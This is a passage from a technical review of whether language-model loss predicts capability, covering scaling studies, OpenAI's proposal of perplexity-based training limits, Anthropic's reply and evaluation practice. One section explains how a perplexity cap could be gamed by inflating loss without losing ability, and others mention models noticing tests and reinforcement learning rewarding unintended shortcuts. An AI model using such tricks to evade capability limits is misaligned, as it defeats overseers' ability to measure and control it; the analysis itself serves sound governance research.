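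Lourie and colleagues rely on the correspondence to save money. If it holds, researchers can compare two designs by training small models and expect the one with the lower loss to be more capable. But small models are sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. Among models with 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues could not see any regular relationship between model size and loss when they tried 4 or 16 settings at each size, but they could estimate it accurately with 256. A researcher who tries only a few settings may therefore choose the worse design because it got a better learning rate by chance. Lourie and colleagues recommend the method only for research that changes the model but not the data.

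What if the data differ, but only because a developer has run out of new text? Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on samples of one corpus, Dolma-3. In some runs the model saw each document once. In others it saw the same documents repeatedly, or read paraphrases of them. The researchers fitted the held-out loss with

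$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of new tokens and $D'$ the number of repeated or paraphrased ones. The factor $\eta$ measures how much one of those extra tokens is worth compared with a new one. If $\eta$ is 0.5, ten billion repeated tokens lower the loss as much as five billion new ones.

Qin and colleagues subtract the part of the loss that depends on model size and plot the rest against the effective number of tokens, $D + \eta D'$. All the runs then lie close to a single curve. The curve does not involve benchmarks, but they also confirm that improvements in held-out loss carried over to benchmark results across their training settings. Loss and benchmark results therefore agree slightly beyond the case of identical data, since the paraphrases recast documents as questions, mathematics, FAQs or tables,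 although every run still drew on the same corpus.

Benchmark accuracy can also follow a simple law of its own. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed and found that a power law describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. With $C$ for the training budget, such a law has the form

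$$-\log(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose accuracy is 50% and each tenfold increase in the training budget halves the negative logarithm of accuracy. Three such increases raise accuracy to 71%, then 84%, then 92%. Krajewski and colleagues dispute the view that task results are too erratic to forecast. But they predict accuracy directly from the training budget, so their result does not establish that loss is the best predictor.

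### Tasks with erratic scores

Many tasks behave less regularly. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lourie and other coauthors, which found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On some tasks, performance stays flat and then jumps. On others, it falls as models grow, or falls and then recovers. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, report that the 2025 study also found that even small changes to an experiment could make a scaling pattern disappear.

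This is consistent with the perplexity-capability correspondence. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data to the same loss do equally well. The 39% figure concerns a harder problem, predicting how well a larger model will do from the results of smaller ones. Two models with the same loss can have the same score on a task even if nobody can predict how the score will change when the loss falls further.

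Scoring rules cause some of the jumps. Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long, the evaluator accepts it only if every token is right, and the model gets each token right with the same independent probability:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Share of answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 60.5% |

The loss falls by about 0.05 in the first step and 0.04 in the second, but almost all the gain in accuracy comes in the second. Carefully chosen metrics, such as the probability of the correct answer, can smooth out some of this unevenness, but according to Lourie and colleagues, they don't remove all of it.

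Random error also matters, especially when researchers compare checkpoints from one training run. Suppose a later checkpoint's true accuracy is half a percentage point higher than an earlier one's, and exactly one of the two answers correctly on 10% of questions. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the later checkpoint will score lower about a third of the time. Held-out loss is usually far less noisy because it can average over millions of tokens. A drop in one benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that training has made the model worse, unless the drop also appears on other tasks or in other runs.

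### Molecules: a lower loss and worse transfer

Sagawa and Kojima's results in chemistry are hard to explain as noise. They trained chemical language models, which learn from molecules written as strings of symbols for atoms and bonds, to fill in masked symbols. They then tested the models on 36 tasks that involve predicting a property of a molecule, 24 of them from quantum chemistry.

They tested each model with fine-tuning and with a linear probe. For fine-tuning, they added a small output layer and updated the whole model on the task's labelled data. For the linear probe, they froze the model and trained only a linear layer on its internal vectors. The probe measures how easily a simple classifier or regression can use what the model learned in pretraining. They then increased one training resource at a time.

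| What increased | Range | Pretraining loss | Results on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Seven models, up to 204 million parameters | Fell | Mostly improved |
| Amount of data | 0.7 to 42.4 billion tokens | Fell | Typically improved up to 2.7 billion tokens, then stalled or worsened |
| Length of training | 17 checkpoints over four passes through the data | Fell | Levelled off early with fine-tuning and tended to worsen with a linear probe |

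Over the course of the third experiment, lower loss was associated with worse linear-probe results on 26 of the 36 tasks. These 26 results are not independent, because the tasks are related and the checkpoints all came from one small model. But the trend also appeared in averages over groups of tasks.

Neither differences between the training and test molecules nor memorisation of repeated data explains the divergence. Sagawa and Kojima found that the loss fell on the test molecules as well. Performance peaked during the model's first pass through the training data, before any of it was repeated, and the loss on held-out molecules kept falling afterwards.

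Sagawa and Kojima suggest that long training can over-optimise a model for filling in symbols. This is plausible because a linear probe depends on the model's internal vectors, which can change while its predictions hardly do. They also tried two substitutes for loss, one based on the curvature of the loss surface and the other on how well the pretraining and task gradients align, but neither reliably predicted the task results.

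This third experiment used fixed training data, as did the studies where loss and capability agree. Fixed data therefore do not guarantee agreement when another stage of training follows. The chemistry models are much smaller than current language models and have a different objective, so the result is only weak evidence of how often loss and capability disagree in current language models.

### OpenAI's record of loss

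Developers rarely publish the pretraining loss of their commercial models. OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. A predictor is equivalent to a compressor because a token with probability $p$ can be stored in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a model that predicts text better can store it in less space.

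On this view, better compression is the main way surprising new capabilities emerge, so perplexity could serve as a common measure of general intelligence, no matter how much of the research AI systems did themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a related argument that a limit on computing power misses improvements in how efficiently developers use it, which appear to be a large part of recent progress. Perplexity reflects these improvements when they make pretraining more effective.

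overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. OpenAI measured them on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. As Raschka explains, log-perplexity here uses natural logarithms, so each figure converts to a perplexity and to a typical probability (the geometric mean) for the correct token:

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
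|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Small differences in loss add up over a long text. On a 1,000-token file, a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token saves 150 nats, or about 216 bits. Loss on ordinary company code fell alongside a breakthrough in mathematics. A general ability could explain both, but with only a handful of models from one developer, we can't rule out separate causes, such as better mathematical training.

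Pachocki proposes a set of common limits. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Developers would commit not to go past a certain level until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

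Pachocki does not know which capabilities will appear in the 0.68–0.70 window, and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He expects the main methods of auditing models to keep getting less reliable, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested. He would base the limits on perplexity "and other measurements". He notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. Perplexity therefore does not reflect the improvement when a model solves far more problems by thinking first. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of held-out code is small.

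In the same record, loss barely changed over a long period while models became much more useful. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason before answering, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

That period ended abruptly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the later rate, log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months. Someone judging OpenAI's models by loss would have missed most of their progress before 2026 but noticed much of it since.

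Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split the same text into fewer tokens, and each token carries more of the total loss. Without a correction, models from GPT-4o on would look worse than they are, and some of the flat period could be an artefact of the change.

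Comparisons between companies have the same problem on a larger scale. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's tokeniser uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. With 30% more tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a log-perplexity of 0.70 instead of 0.91, at the edge of the window that Pachocki thinks needs special care. Measuring loss in bits per byte would remove the difference, and OpenAI staff replied to the criticism by saying that the adjustment was not hard to make.

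### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December with its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit because pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, adds that people can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

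oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, gives Kaplan's examples. The last column is AECI, an index of overall capability on which higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
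| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores below o1 and o3. The main difference is that o1 and o3 were trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were not. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores ten points higher, as Pachocki would expect. Loss seems to matter when the training after pretraining is similar, but that later training can outweigh it.

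Kaplan picked these models to make a point, so they show how large the differences can be at a given loss, not how large they usually are. Two base models with equal loss also may not be equally good starting points for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only answers that the model sometimes produces, and the work on coverage showed that average loss can fail to reveal whether the model produces them.

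A second drawback in oaoage's summary is that developers can shift the number by changing the training setup or the evaluation format. The third is that if a limit on loss stops developers from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including shortcuts the developer did not intend. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman likewise asked whether OpenAI was suggesting that all post-training be allowed.

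Pachocki's proposal includes other measurements, which could provide an answer, but it does not specify them. Kaplan would combine several indicators, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both want shared measures and more published data, and neither proposes relying on loss alone. They disagree about how reliable loss remains once there is something to gain by changing it.

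### Raising the loss on purpose

Under an upper limit on capability, a developer would want a model whose loss makes it look less capable than it is. Researchers usually worry about the opposite, that a developer will make a score look better than it should.

This is easy to do in principle. Take a model with a log-perplexity of 0.69 and add a token that never occurs in any text. At every step, move a share $\varepsilon$ of the model's probability to that token and scale down the rest to match. The log-perplexity rises by

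$$-\log(1 - \varepsilon)$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 6.8%, the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.76. If the developer then blocks the extra token whenever the model is in use, the remaining probabilities return to exactly what they were, so the model has lost no ability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the more extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

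An auditor who could inspect the probabilities would catch either trick. Subtler methods would be harder to spot. For example, a developer could exclude text resembling the evaluation set from pretraining, or train the model to be slightly underconfident, which raises the loss without changing which answer the model ranks first. Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the capabilities a developer cares about. Davidmanheim replies that a pretrained model's perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but concedes that sabotaging it on a particular dataset would be trivial.

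Both can be right, because perplexity is easy to raise but hard to lower without building a better predictor, provided that the test text has not leaked into training. That makes it a good measure for a developer trying to improve a model, but a rule that rewards high perplexity loses this advantage. Keeping the test text secret would prevent developers from tuning a model to it, but wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the extra-token trick works on any text.

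### Capability at a fixed perplexity

How much do models improve without any improvement in perplexity? Ivanov tried to answer this with a regression on models whose weights are public. The data consist of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. Ivanov fitted

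$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times (\text{log-perplexity of the base model}) + c \times (\text{release date}) + \text{error}$$

after adjusting log-perplexity for differences between tokenisers. The coefficient $c$ came out at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two models have base models with equal perplexity and one came out a year later, the regression predicts that the later one will score 6.9 points higher.

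For comparison, Ivanov estimated that the best open-weight reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52% of this one, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that, if the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Such a slowdown may still be worthwhile, or even the right amount.

Toby Ord, a philosopher, had criticized OpenAI's chart on the grounds that recent models train on more code, so loss on code may exaggerate their general improvement. Ivanov measured perplexity on nine datasets, grouped into web text, code and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended. Perplexities on the three groups correlated strongly, and the main result hardly depended on which group Ivanov used. This suggests that loss on code doesn't greatly exaggerate the improvement of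 open-weight models, but it could still do so in OpenAI's data.

Perplexity and release date together explain 90% of the variance in the index ($R^2 = 0.90$). Newer models tend to have lower perplexity and higher scores, so either variable alone could account for much of the variance. Having only 19 models also makes the two hard to separate precisely, which is one reason for the wide interval on the 52%.

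The coefficient on release date includes everything that changed over those 18 months and did not show up in perplexity, so it is not a measure of post-training either. These changes include better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and perhaps benchmark questions in the training data. The coefficient can also include improvements in pretraining. If post-training contributed nothing, better pretraining raised capability by 10 points a year, and only half of this gain was visible in perplexity on the test text, the coefficient would be 5 points a year at fixed perplexity, all of it due to pretraining.

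The two rates in the ratio also describe different groups. The 6.9 points come from all 19 models, including mediocre ones, while the 13.3 points describe the best model at each date. If the leading developers improve their post-training faster than the rest, 52% is too low for them. All 19 are also reasoning models, so the regression leaves out the gain from introducing reasoning, which separates o1 from GPT-4o in Kaplan's table.

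Ivanov left out one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it was too large to run. Simple changes to the method had little effect on the estimate. More drastic ones, such as using models from only one developer, moved it further, though 52% stayed within the error bars each time. These checks help show how open-weight models have improved so far. Predicting the effect of a cap is harder, because no developer in the data was working under one. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining might move staff and computing power to post-training and progress faster than 6.9 points a year. Progress could also be slower, if post-training ran out of easy gains without better base models to build on. Ivanov names a cap as one case where it is especially uncertain whether the trend would hold.

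## What evaluators should report

Evaluators should choose which score to report first based on what the model is for. If it will compress data, that score should be likelihood, because negative log-likelihood in base 2 is the number of bits an ideal code needs to store the data. *Parameter Golf* (2026) describes a contest that scores compact language models this way, in bits per byte. Likelihood should also come first in density estimation, where the goal is the distribution itself, and in comparing probabilistic forecasts, such as two forecasters' estimates of the chance of rain.

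For a tagger, parser, topic model or assistant, evaluators should report the task score as the main result and likelihood as a diagnostic. They can use likelihood to detect that training has not converged or that a search got stuck, but not to establish that the output is right.

### When test likelihood and the goal disagree

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give an example from image generation. Take a good model of images with density $p$, and mix it with white noise, whose density is $q$:

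$$0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)$$

A mixture that samples from a model $p$ 1% of the time and outputs noise the other 99% has a density of at least $0.01\,p(x)$. Its log-likelihood is therefore at most $\log 100$, or 4.61 nats, per image below that of $p$. The log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the mixture could easily have a higher log-likelihood than a model whose pictures all look plausible.

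The mixture is nearly useless for generating pictures but about as good as the original model for classifying them. A real photograph is so improbable under the white noise component that, given the photograph, nearly all the posterior weight falls on the good component.

Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, found a reversal in ordinary linear regression. Each value of $y$ was $x$ plus noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. One model had the right line but assumed normal noise. The other assumed Laplace noise, but its line had to cross the vertical axis at 0.45 instead of 0. They fitted both by maximum likelihood to 100,000 points and tested them on 395,000 more.

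| Model | Test log-likelihood per point | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Right line, wrong noise | −1.420 | 1.000 |
| Wrong line, right noise | −1.389 | 1.025 |

Both differences are much larger than the sampling error. The second model describes the spread of outcomes better, but the first gives better single predictions. Deshpande and colleagues advise researchers to state the goal of an analysis and then choose a metric that fits it. They don't conclude that test likelihood is a bad measure.

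### A reporting protocol

When the task score leads, a report on a learned structured model should include:

1. the likelihood and the task score of every run, with the spread over random seeds;
2. simple baselines, and the scores of the same kind of model trained on labelled data;
3. curves of likelihood and accuracy for training that starts from labelled estimates;
4. more than one mapping from hidden states to tags;
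5. accuracy and calibration as separate figures;
6. likelihoods measured on the same data and in the same units.

Averages over runs hide whether likelihood and accuracy rise together, and a single run can't show how much either depends on chance. Large language models are too expensive to train many times, but the last checkpoints of a single run can help identify noisy benchmarks. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random initial weights, and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between runs were mostly the ones whose scores also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run ($R^2$ of 0.82 and 0.86). On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy over the final 30 checkpoints had a range of 1.7 percentage points, so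 a smaller gain measured at one checkpoint is weak evidence of improvement.

Baselines help readers avoid mistaking a weak result for learning. In one of Elworthy's experiments, giving every word its most frequent tag beat EM from an uninformed start by almost 14 points on ambiguous words. Training the same model with labels shows how accurate the model family can be. The labelled score is not a strict ceiling, because training on joint likelihood doesn't aim directly at accuracy, but it helps readers interpret the unsupervised score. An F1 of 50 is close to the labelled result if the same grammar reaches 55 with labels, and far below it if the grammar reaches 85.

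Evaluators should also report the marginal likelihood that the model trained with labels assigns to the same raw training text. If it is lower than that of the model trained without labels, the problem is the objective; if it is higher, the problem is the search. Evaluators should also plot accuracy and likelihood during unsupervised training that starts from the labelled model, to show how quickly accuracy falls as likelihood rises. These runs should be long, since accuracy in Johnson's runs fell early and later recovered.

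The choice of mapping can reverse a ranking, as it did for Johnson. According to *Review of Unsupervised POS Tagging and Its Implications on Language Acquisition* (2023), many-to-1 accuracy generally rises as states are added, while 1-to-1 accuracy falls, so a researcher could improve either score just by changing the number of states. *Controlling Complexity in Part-of-Speech Induction* (2014) notes that the 1-to-1 mapping gives little credit for the information split or merged states still provide about the tags.

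It is therefore worth adding a measure that needs no mapping, such as variation of information or V-measure. With $T$ for the gold tags, $C$ for the model's states and $H$ for entropy, V-measure is the harmonic mean of

$$h = 1 - \frac{H(T \mid C)}{H(T)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad c = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid T)}{H(C)}$$

V-measure combines homogeneity, which is high when each state contains a single tag, and completeness, which is high when each tag stays in a single state. For the earlier text of 60 nouns and 40 verbs, where the two mappings gave 100% and 75%, V-measure is 0.77. *Modelling the Lexicon in Unsupervised Part of Speech Induction* (2014) cites evidence that V-measure is more stable when the number of tags varies, but notes that this advantage disappears when the number is fixed.

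The experiments of Headden and colleagues showed that none of these measures establishes whether the tags are useful, so anyone who wants tags for a grammar learner should test them in that learner. There is also no agreed set of scores. Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman (2010) observed in *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction* that disagreement over how to evaluate taggers made them difficult to compare.

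Berta and colleagues offer a practical way to estimate calibration error, which is to measure how much temperature scaling reduces log loss. Evaluators could then report that the earlier model, with a log loss of 0.69 nats, is 90% accurate and that overconfidence accounts for 0.37 nats of its loss. More common methods group predictions into bins by confidence, which gives biased estimates.

A temperature fitted on one kind of data may not suit another. In the parity experiment of Veličković and colleagues, for example, a temperature fitted on short strings might not have corrected the most accurate checkpoint's overconfidence on long strings. Evaluators should fit the temperature on data like the data they care about, or report calibration on both kinds.

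### Making likelihoods comparable

Bits per byte corrects for different tokenisers, and the correction can be large. In the Parameter Golf contest, a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens averages about 2.4 bytes per token, and one of 8,192 tokens averages about 3.7. Two models with the contest's starting score of 1.2244 bits per byte would predict the text equally well, but log-perplexity would be 2.04 nats per token with the small vocabulary and 3.14 with the large one.

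The byte count must cover the same text as the loss. Suppose a document has 10,000 bytes, but the model's context window holds only the first 4,000, and the total loss on those is 3,200 bits. The correct figure is 0.80 bits per byte, but dividing by the length of the whole document would give 0.32. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenisers, avoids this error by scaling the document's original length by the fraction of the text that the model scored.

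However, bits per byte is not comparable across scripts. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes that a Khmer character typically takes three bytes, while a Latin character takes one. If a sentence and its translation both have 40 characters and a model needs 48 bits to encode each, the score is 1.2 bits per byte in the Latin script and 0.4 in Khmer. Comparing the total bits for the two sentences removes the effect of the script.

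Preprocessing also affects likelihoods. Some parsing studies replace rare words with a single symbol, which makes the text easier to predict, so likelihoods from studies with different vocabularies are not comparable. An image model that treats whole-number pixel values as continuous can raise its density without limit by putting narrow spikes on the whole numbers. Theis and colleagues recommend adding uniform noise to the pixels, which keeps the average log-likelihood at or below that of a matching model of the original whole numbers.

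### Selection loss

A correlation between likelihood and accuracy doesn't show how accurate a model will be when someone chooses it by likelihood. Suppose a researcher trains a parser five times. The last column shows a second parser with the same likelihoods and the same five F1 scores in a different order.

| Run | Log-likelihood per word | F1 of the first parser | F1 of the second parser |
|---|---|---|---|
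| 1 | −6.10 | 48 | 52 |
| 2 | −6.05 | 55 | 50 |
| 3 | −6.02 | 52 | 55 |
| 4 | −5.98 | 57 | 48 |
| 5 | −5.95 | 50 | 57 |

The rank correlation between likelihood and F1 is 0.3 for both parsers, which suggests that likelihood is a weak but useful guide. Because the correlation depends on all five runs, it doesn't show how good the run with the highest likelihood is. For the first parser, that run has an F1 of 50, which is below the mean of 52.4 and 7 points below the best run. For the second parser, the run with the highest likelihood is also the best one.

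Researchers should therefore report the selection loss beside the correlation. With $A_i$ for the accuracy of run $i$ and $L_i$ for its likelihood, it is

$$\max_i A_i - A_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i L_i$$

The selection loss is 7 points for the first parser and 0 for the second. For comparison, picking a run at random loses 4.6 points on average for both parsers, which is the best score minus the mean. Selecting by likelihood was therefore worse than picking at random for the first parser, but it found a run with the best score for the second.

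Five runs are too few to trust either number. At the usual 5% level, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal of the two rankings would be significant. Selection loss also tends to grow with the number of runs, because the best of 100 is usually further above the average than the best of five, so evaluators should report how many runs they used. With 20 or more runs, a researcher can draw many sets of five and average the selection loss over them. Published correlations, such as the 0.39 across 60 PCFG runs, would be easier to interpret if this average were reported too.

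### Choosing a model without labels

Many parsers described as unsupervised have used labels. *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (Shi, Livescu and Gimpel, 2020) examined neural parsers trained on raw text, whose developers had used gold trees to set hyperparameters or decide when to stop training. The development set had 1,700 labelled sentences. Shi and colleagues retuned four parsers with fewer labels or none. Without labels, they tuned DIORA by its training loss and the other three by perplexity or a bound on it. They also trained a supervised parser on the same labelled sentences. The table shows each parser's F1 on *Wall Street Journal* text.

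| Labelled sentences used | ON-LSTM | Compound PCFG | PRPN | DIORA | Supervised parser | Supervised parser with augmentation and self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 46.6 | – | – |
| 15 | 51.5 | 39.2 | 44.6 | 47.7 | 42.1 | 53.4 |
| 55 | 51.1 | 39.2 | 44.7 | 47.6 | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| 1,700 | 52.0 | 39.2 | 44.9 | 48.0 | 81.2 | 85.1 |

For the four unsupervised parsers, the gap between the first and last rows is close to a selection loss. Tuning without labels did not lower the compound PCFG's score, but it took 13 points off the score of ON-LSTM, a neural language model from which a tree can be extracted. Using 15 labelled sentences moved ON-LSTM from last to first among the four.

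With all 1,700 sentences, the supervised parser scored 29 points more than the best unsupervised parser tuned on the same sentences. The version in the last column was also trained on new sentences, made by swapping phrases between labelled ones, and trained further on its own output. For this version, 15 labelled sentences were enough to beat all four unsupervised parsers.

Shi and colleagues propose that researchers either use no labels at any stage, or use as few as possible and compare the result with a supervised parser trained on the same labels. They want the two settings compared separately. A report should at least state how many labelled sentences the developers used and for which decisions. It should also give the vocabulary size, because F1 changed greatly for all four parsers when Shi and colleagues cut the vocabulary from 35,000 words to 10,000.

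*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) shows that one can estimate accuracy without any labels under certain assumptions. Some assumption is unavoidable, because unlabelled data alone are compatible with any relation between inputs and labels. Steinhardt and Liang assume that the input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent of one another once the label is known, and that the loss breaks down into a sum over the views.

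A simplified case with two labels shows why three views help. Suppose each view yields its own guess and is equally accurate on both labels. If view $i$ has accuracy $a_i$, write $e_i = 2a_i - 1$. Under independence, the rate at which two views agree satisfies

$$2 \times \text{agreement}_{ij} - 1 = e_i e_j$$

Suppose the first two views agree on 74% of inputs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and

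$$e_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

So $e_1$ is 0.8 and the first view is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% and 70% for the other two views, and none of these estimates use labels. Steinhardt and Liang extend this reasoning to many labels and to log loss, without assuming that the model being tested is correct.

Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, because you can't tell from unlabelled data whether the label names have been swapped. Steinhardt and Liang's method therefore reports the lowest loss over all renamings. Dependence between views is a more serious problem. If shared mistakes raised the agreement between the first two views to 84%, the formula would put the first view's accuracy at 98% instead of 90%.

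The method also covers HMMs, where the three views for a tag are the earlier words, the word itself and the later words. These views must be independent given the tag under the true distribution, and in English they are not. For example, knowing that a word is a noun does not make "Francisco" independent of the "San" before it. An estimate of tagging accuracy could therefore fail for the same reason that EM does. Steinhardt and Liang got accurate estimates in an experiment with handwritten digits, but they made the assumption true by building each image from three separate images of the same digit. They leave open what happens when the views are partly dependent. For a tagger or parser, labelling a few dozen sentences is safer.

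### Scoring the correct answer

Benchmark accuracy has a drawback for language models in development. A small model may get almost every hard question wrong, so its score barely changes as it improves. One remedy is to measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answer:

$$-\frac{\log_2 p_\theta(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{question})}{\text{length of the answer in bytes}}$$

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia. One model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.02 and "Sydney" 0.60. A later model gives them 0.30 and 0.45. Both answer "Sydney", so both are wrong, but answer-level bits per byte falls from 0.71 to 0.22. This metric uses the likelihood of the correct answer given the question, so a model can't improve it merely by predicting unrelated text better. It can still rank models differently from accuracy. A third model that gives "Canberra" 0.25 and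 no other answer more than 0.20 gets the question right, but its bits per byte is 0.25, which is worse than the second model's.

Heineman and colleagues tested whether this measure makes benchmarks more dependable. They define a benchmark's signal as the difference between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the mean. If models score between 40 and 50 with a mean of 45, and each model's scores over its last few checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.9, the signal is 0.22, the noise is 0.02 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 11.

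They then used models trained on 25 different text collections to see whether small experiments predict larger ones. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of collections that small and large models rank the same way, and guessing would give 50%. Across benchmarks, its correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.79, while signal or noise alone predicted little of it. The table compares each benchmark's usual score with answer-level bits per byte. Its decision accuracy figures are for predicting the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models from 150-million-parameter models.

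| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
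| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

Choosing training data by the usual scores of small models was no better than chance on the two mathematics benchmarks. Bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the 30 benchmarks.

These results show that the measure is repeatable, but they don't show that it tracks success. Heineman and colleagues' formula for decision accuracy applies the same metric to the small and large models. A score of 90% therefore means that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones, not that it predicts how many problems the large ones solve. A program can also be correct without resembling the reference solution. Answer-level bits per byte is best used as a guide during development, with accuracy reported alongside it once models solve enough problems for accuracy to be informative.

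In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) compares ways of training on the same text many times and reports two likelihood measures, validation loss and answer-level bits per byte on HellaSwag. Min's improved training method lowered both at all three model sizes. Min measured validation loss on a fixed set of 100 million tokens, while two earlier studies used 4 million and 10 million. If errors on different tokens were independent, using 100 million tokens instead of 4 million would cut the sampling error to a fifth.

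### Cost and overfitting to the benchmark

Researchers often choose models by likelihood because it requires no labels, but selecting by accuracy requires only a few. When Shi and colleagues used 15 labelled sentences for selection, ON-LSTM improved by 12.5 points, and every parser did almost as well as with 1,700. Measuring accuracy precisely takes more labels. If a tagger is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, 1,000 labelled words, or about 50 sentences, give an estimate of its accuracy with a standard error of just under one point. That is precise enough to detect a selection loss of 7 points but not to confirm a gain of half a point.

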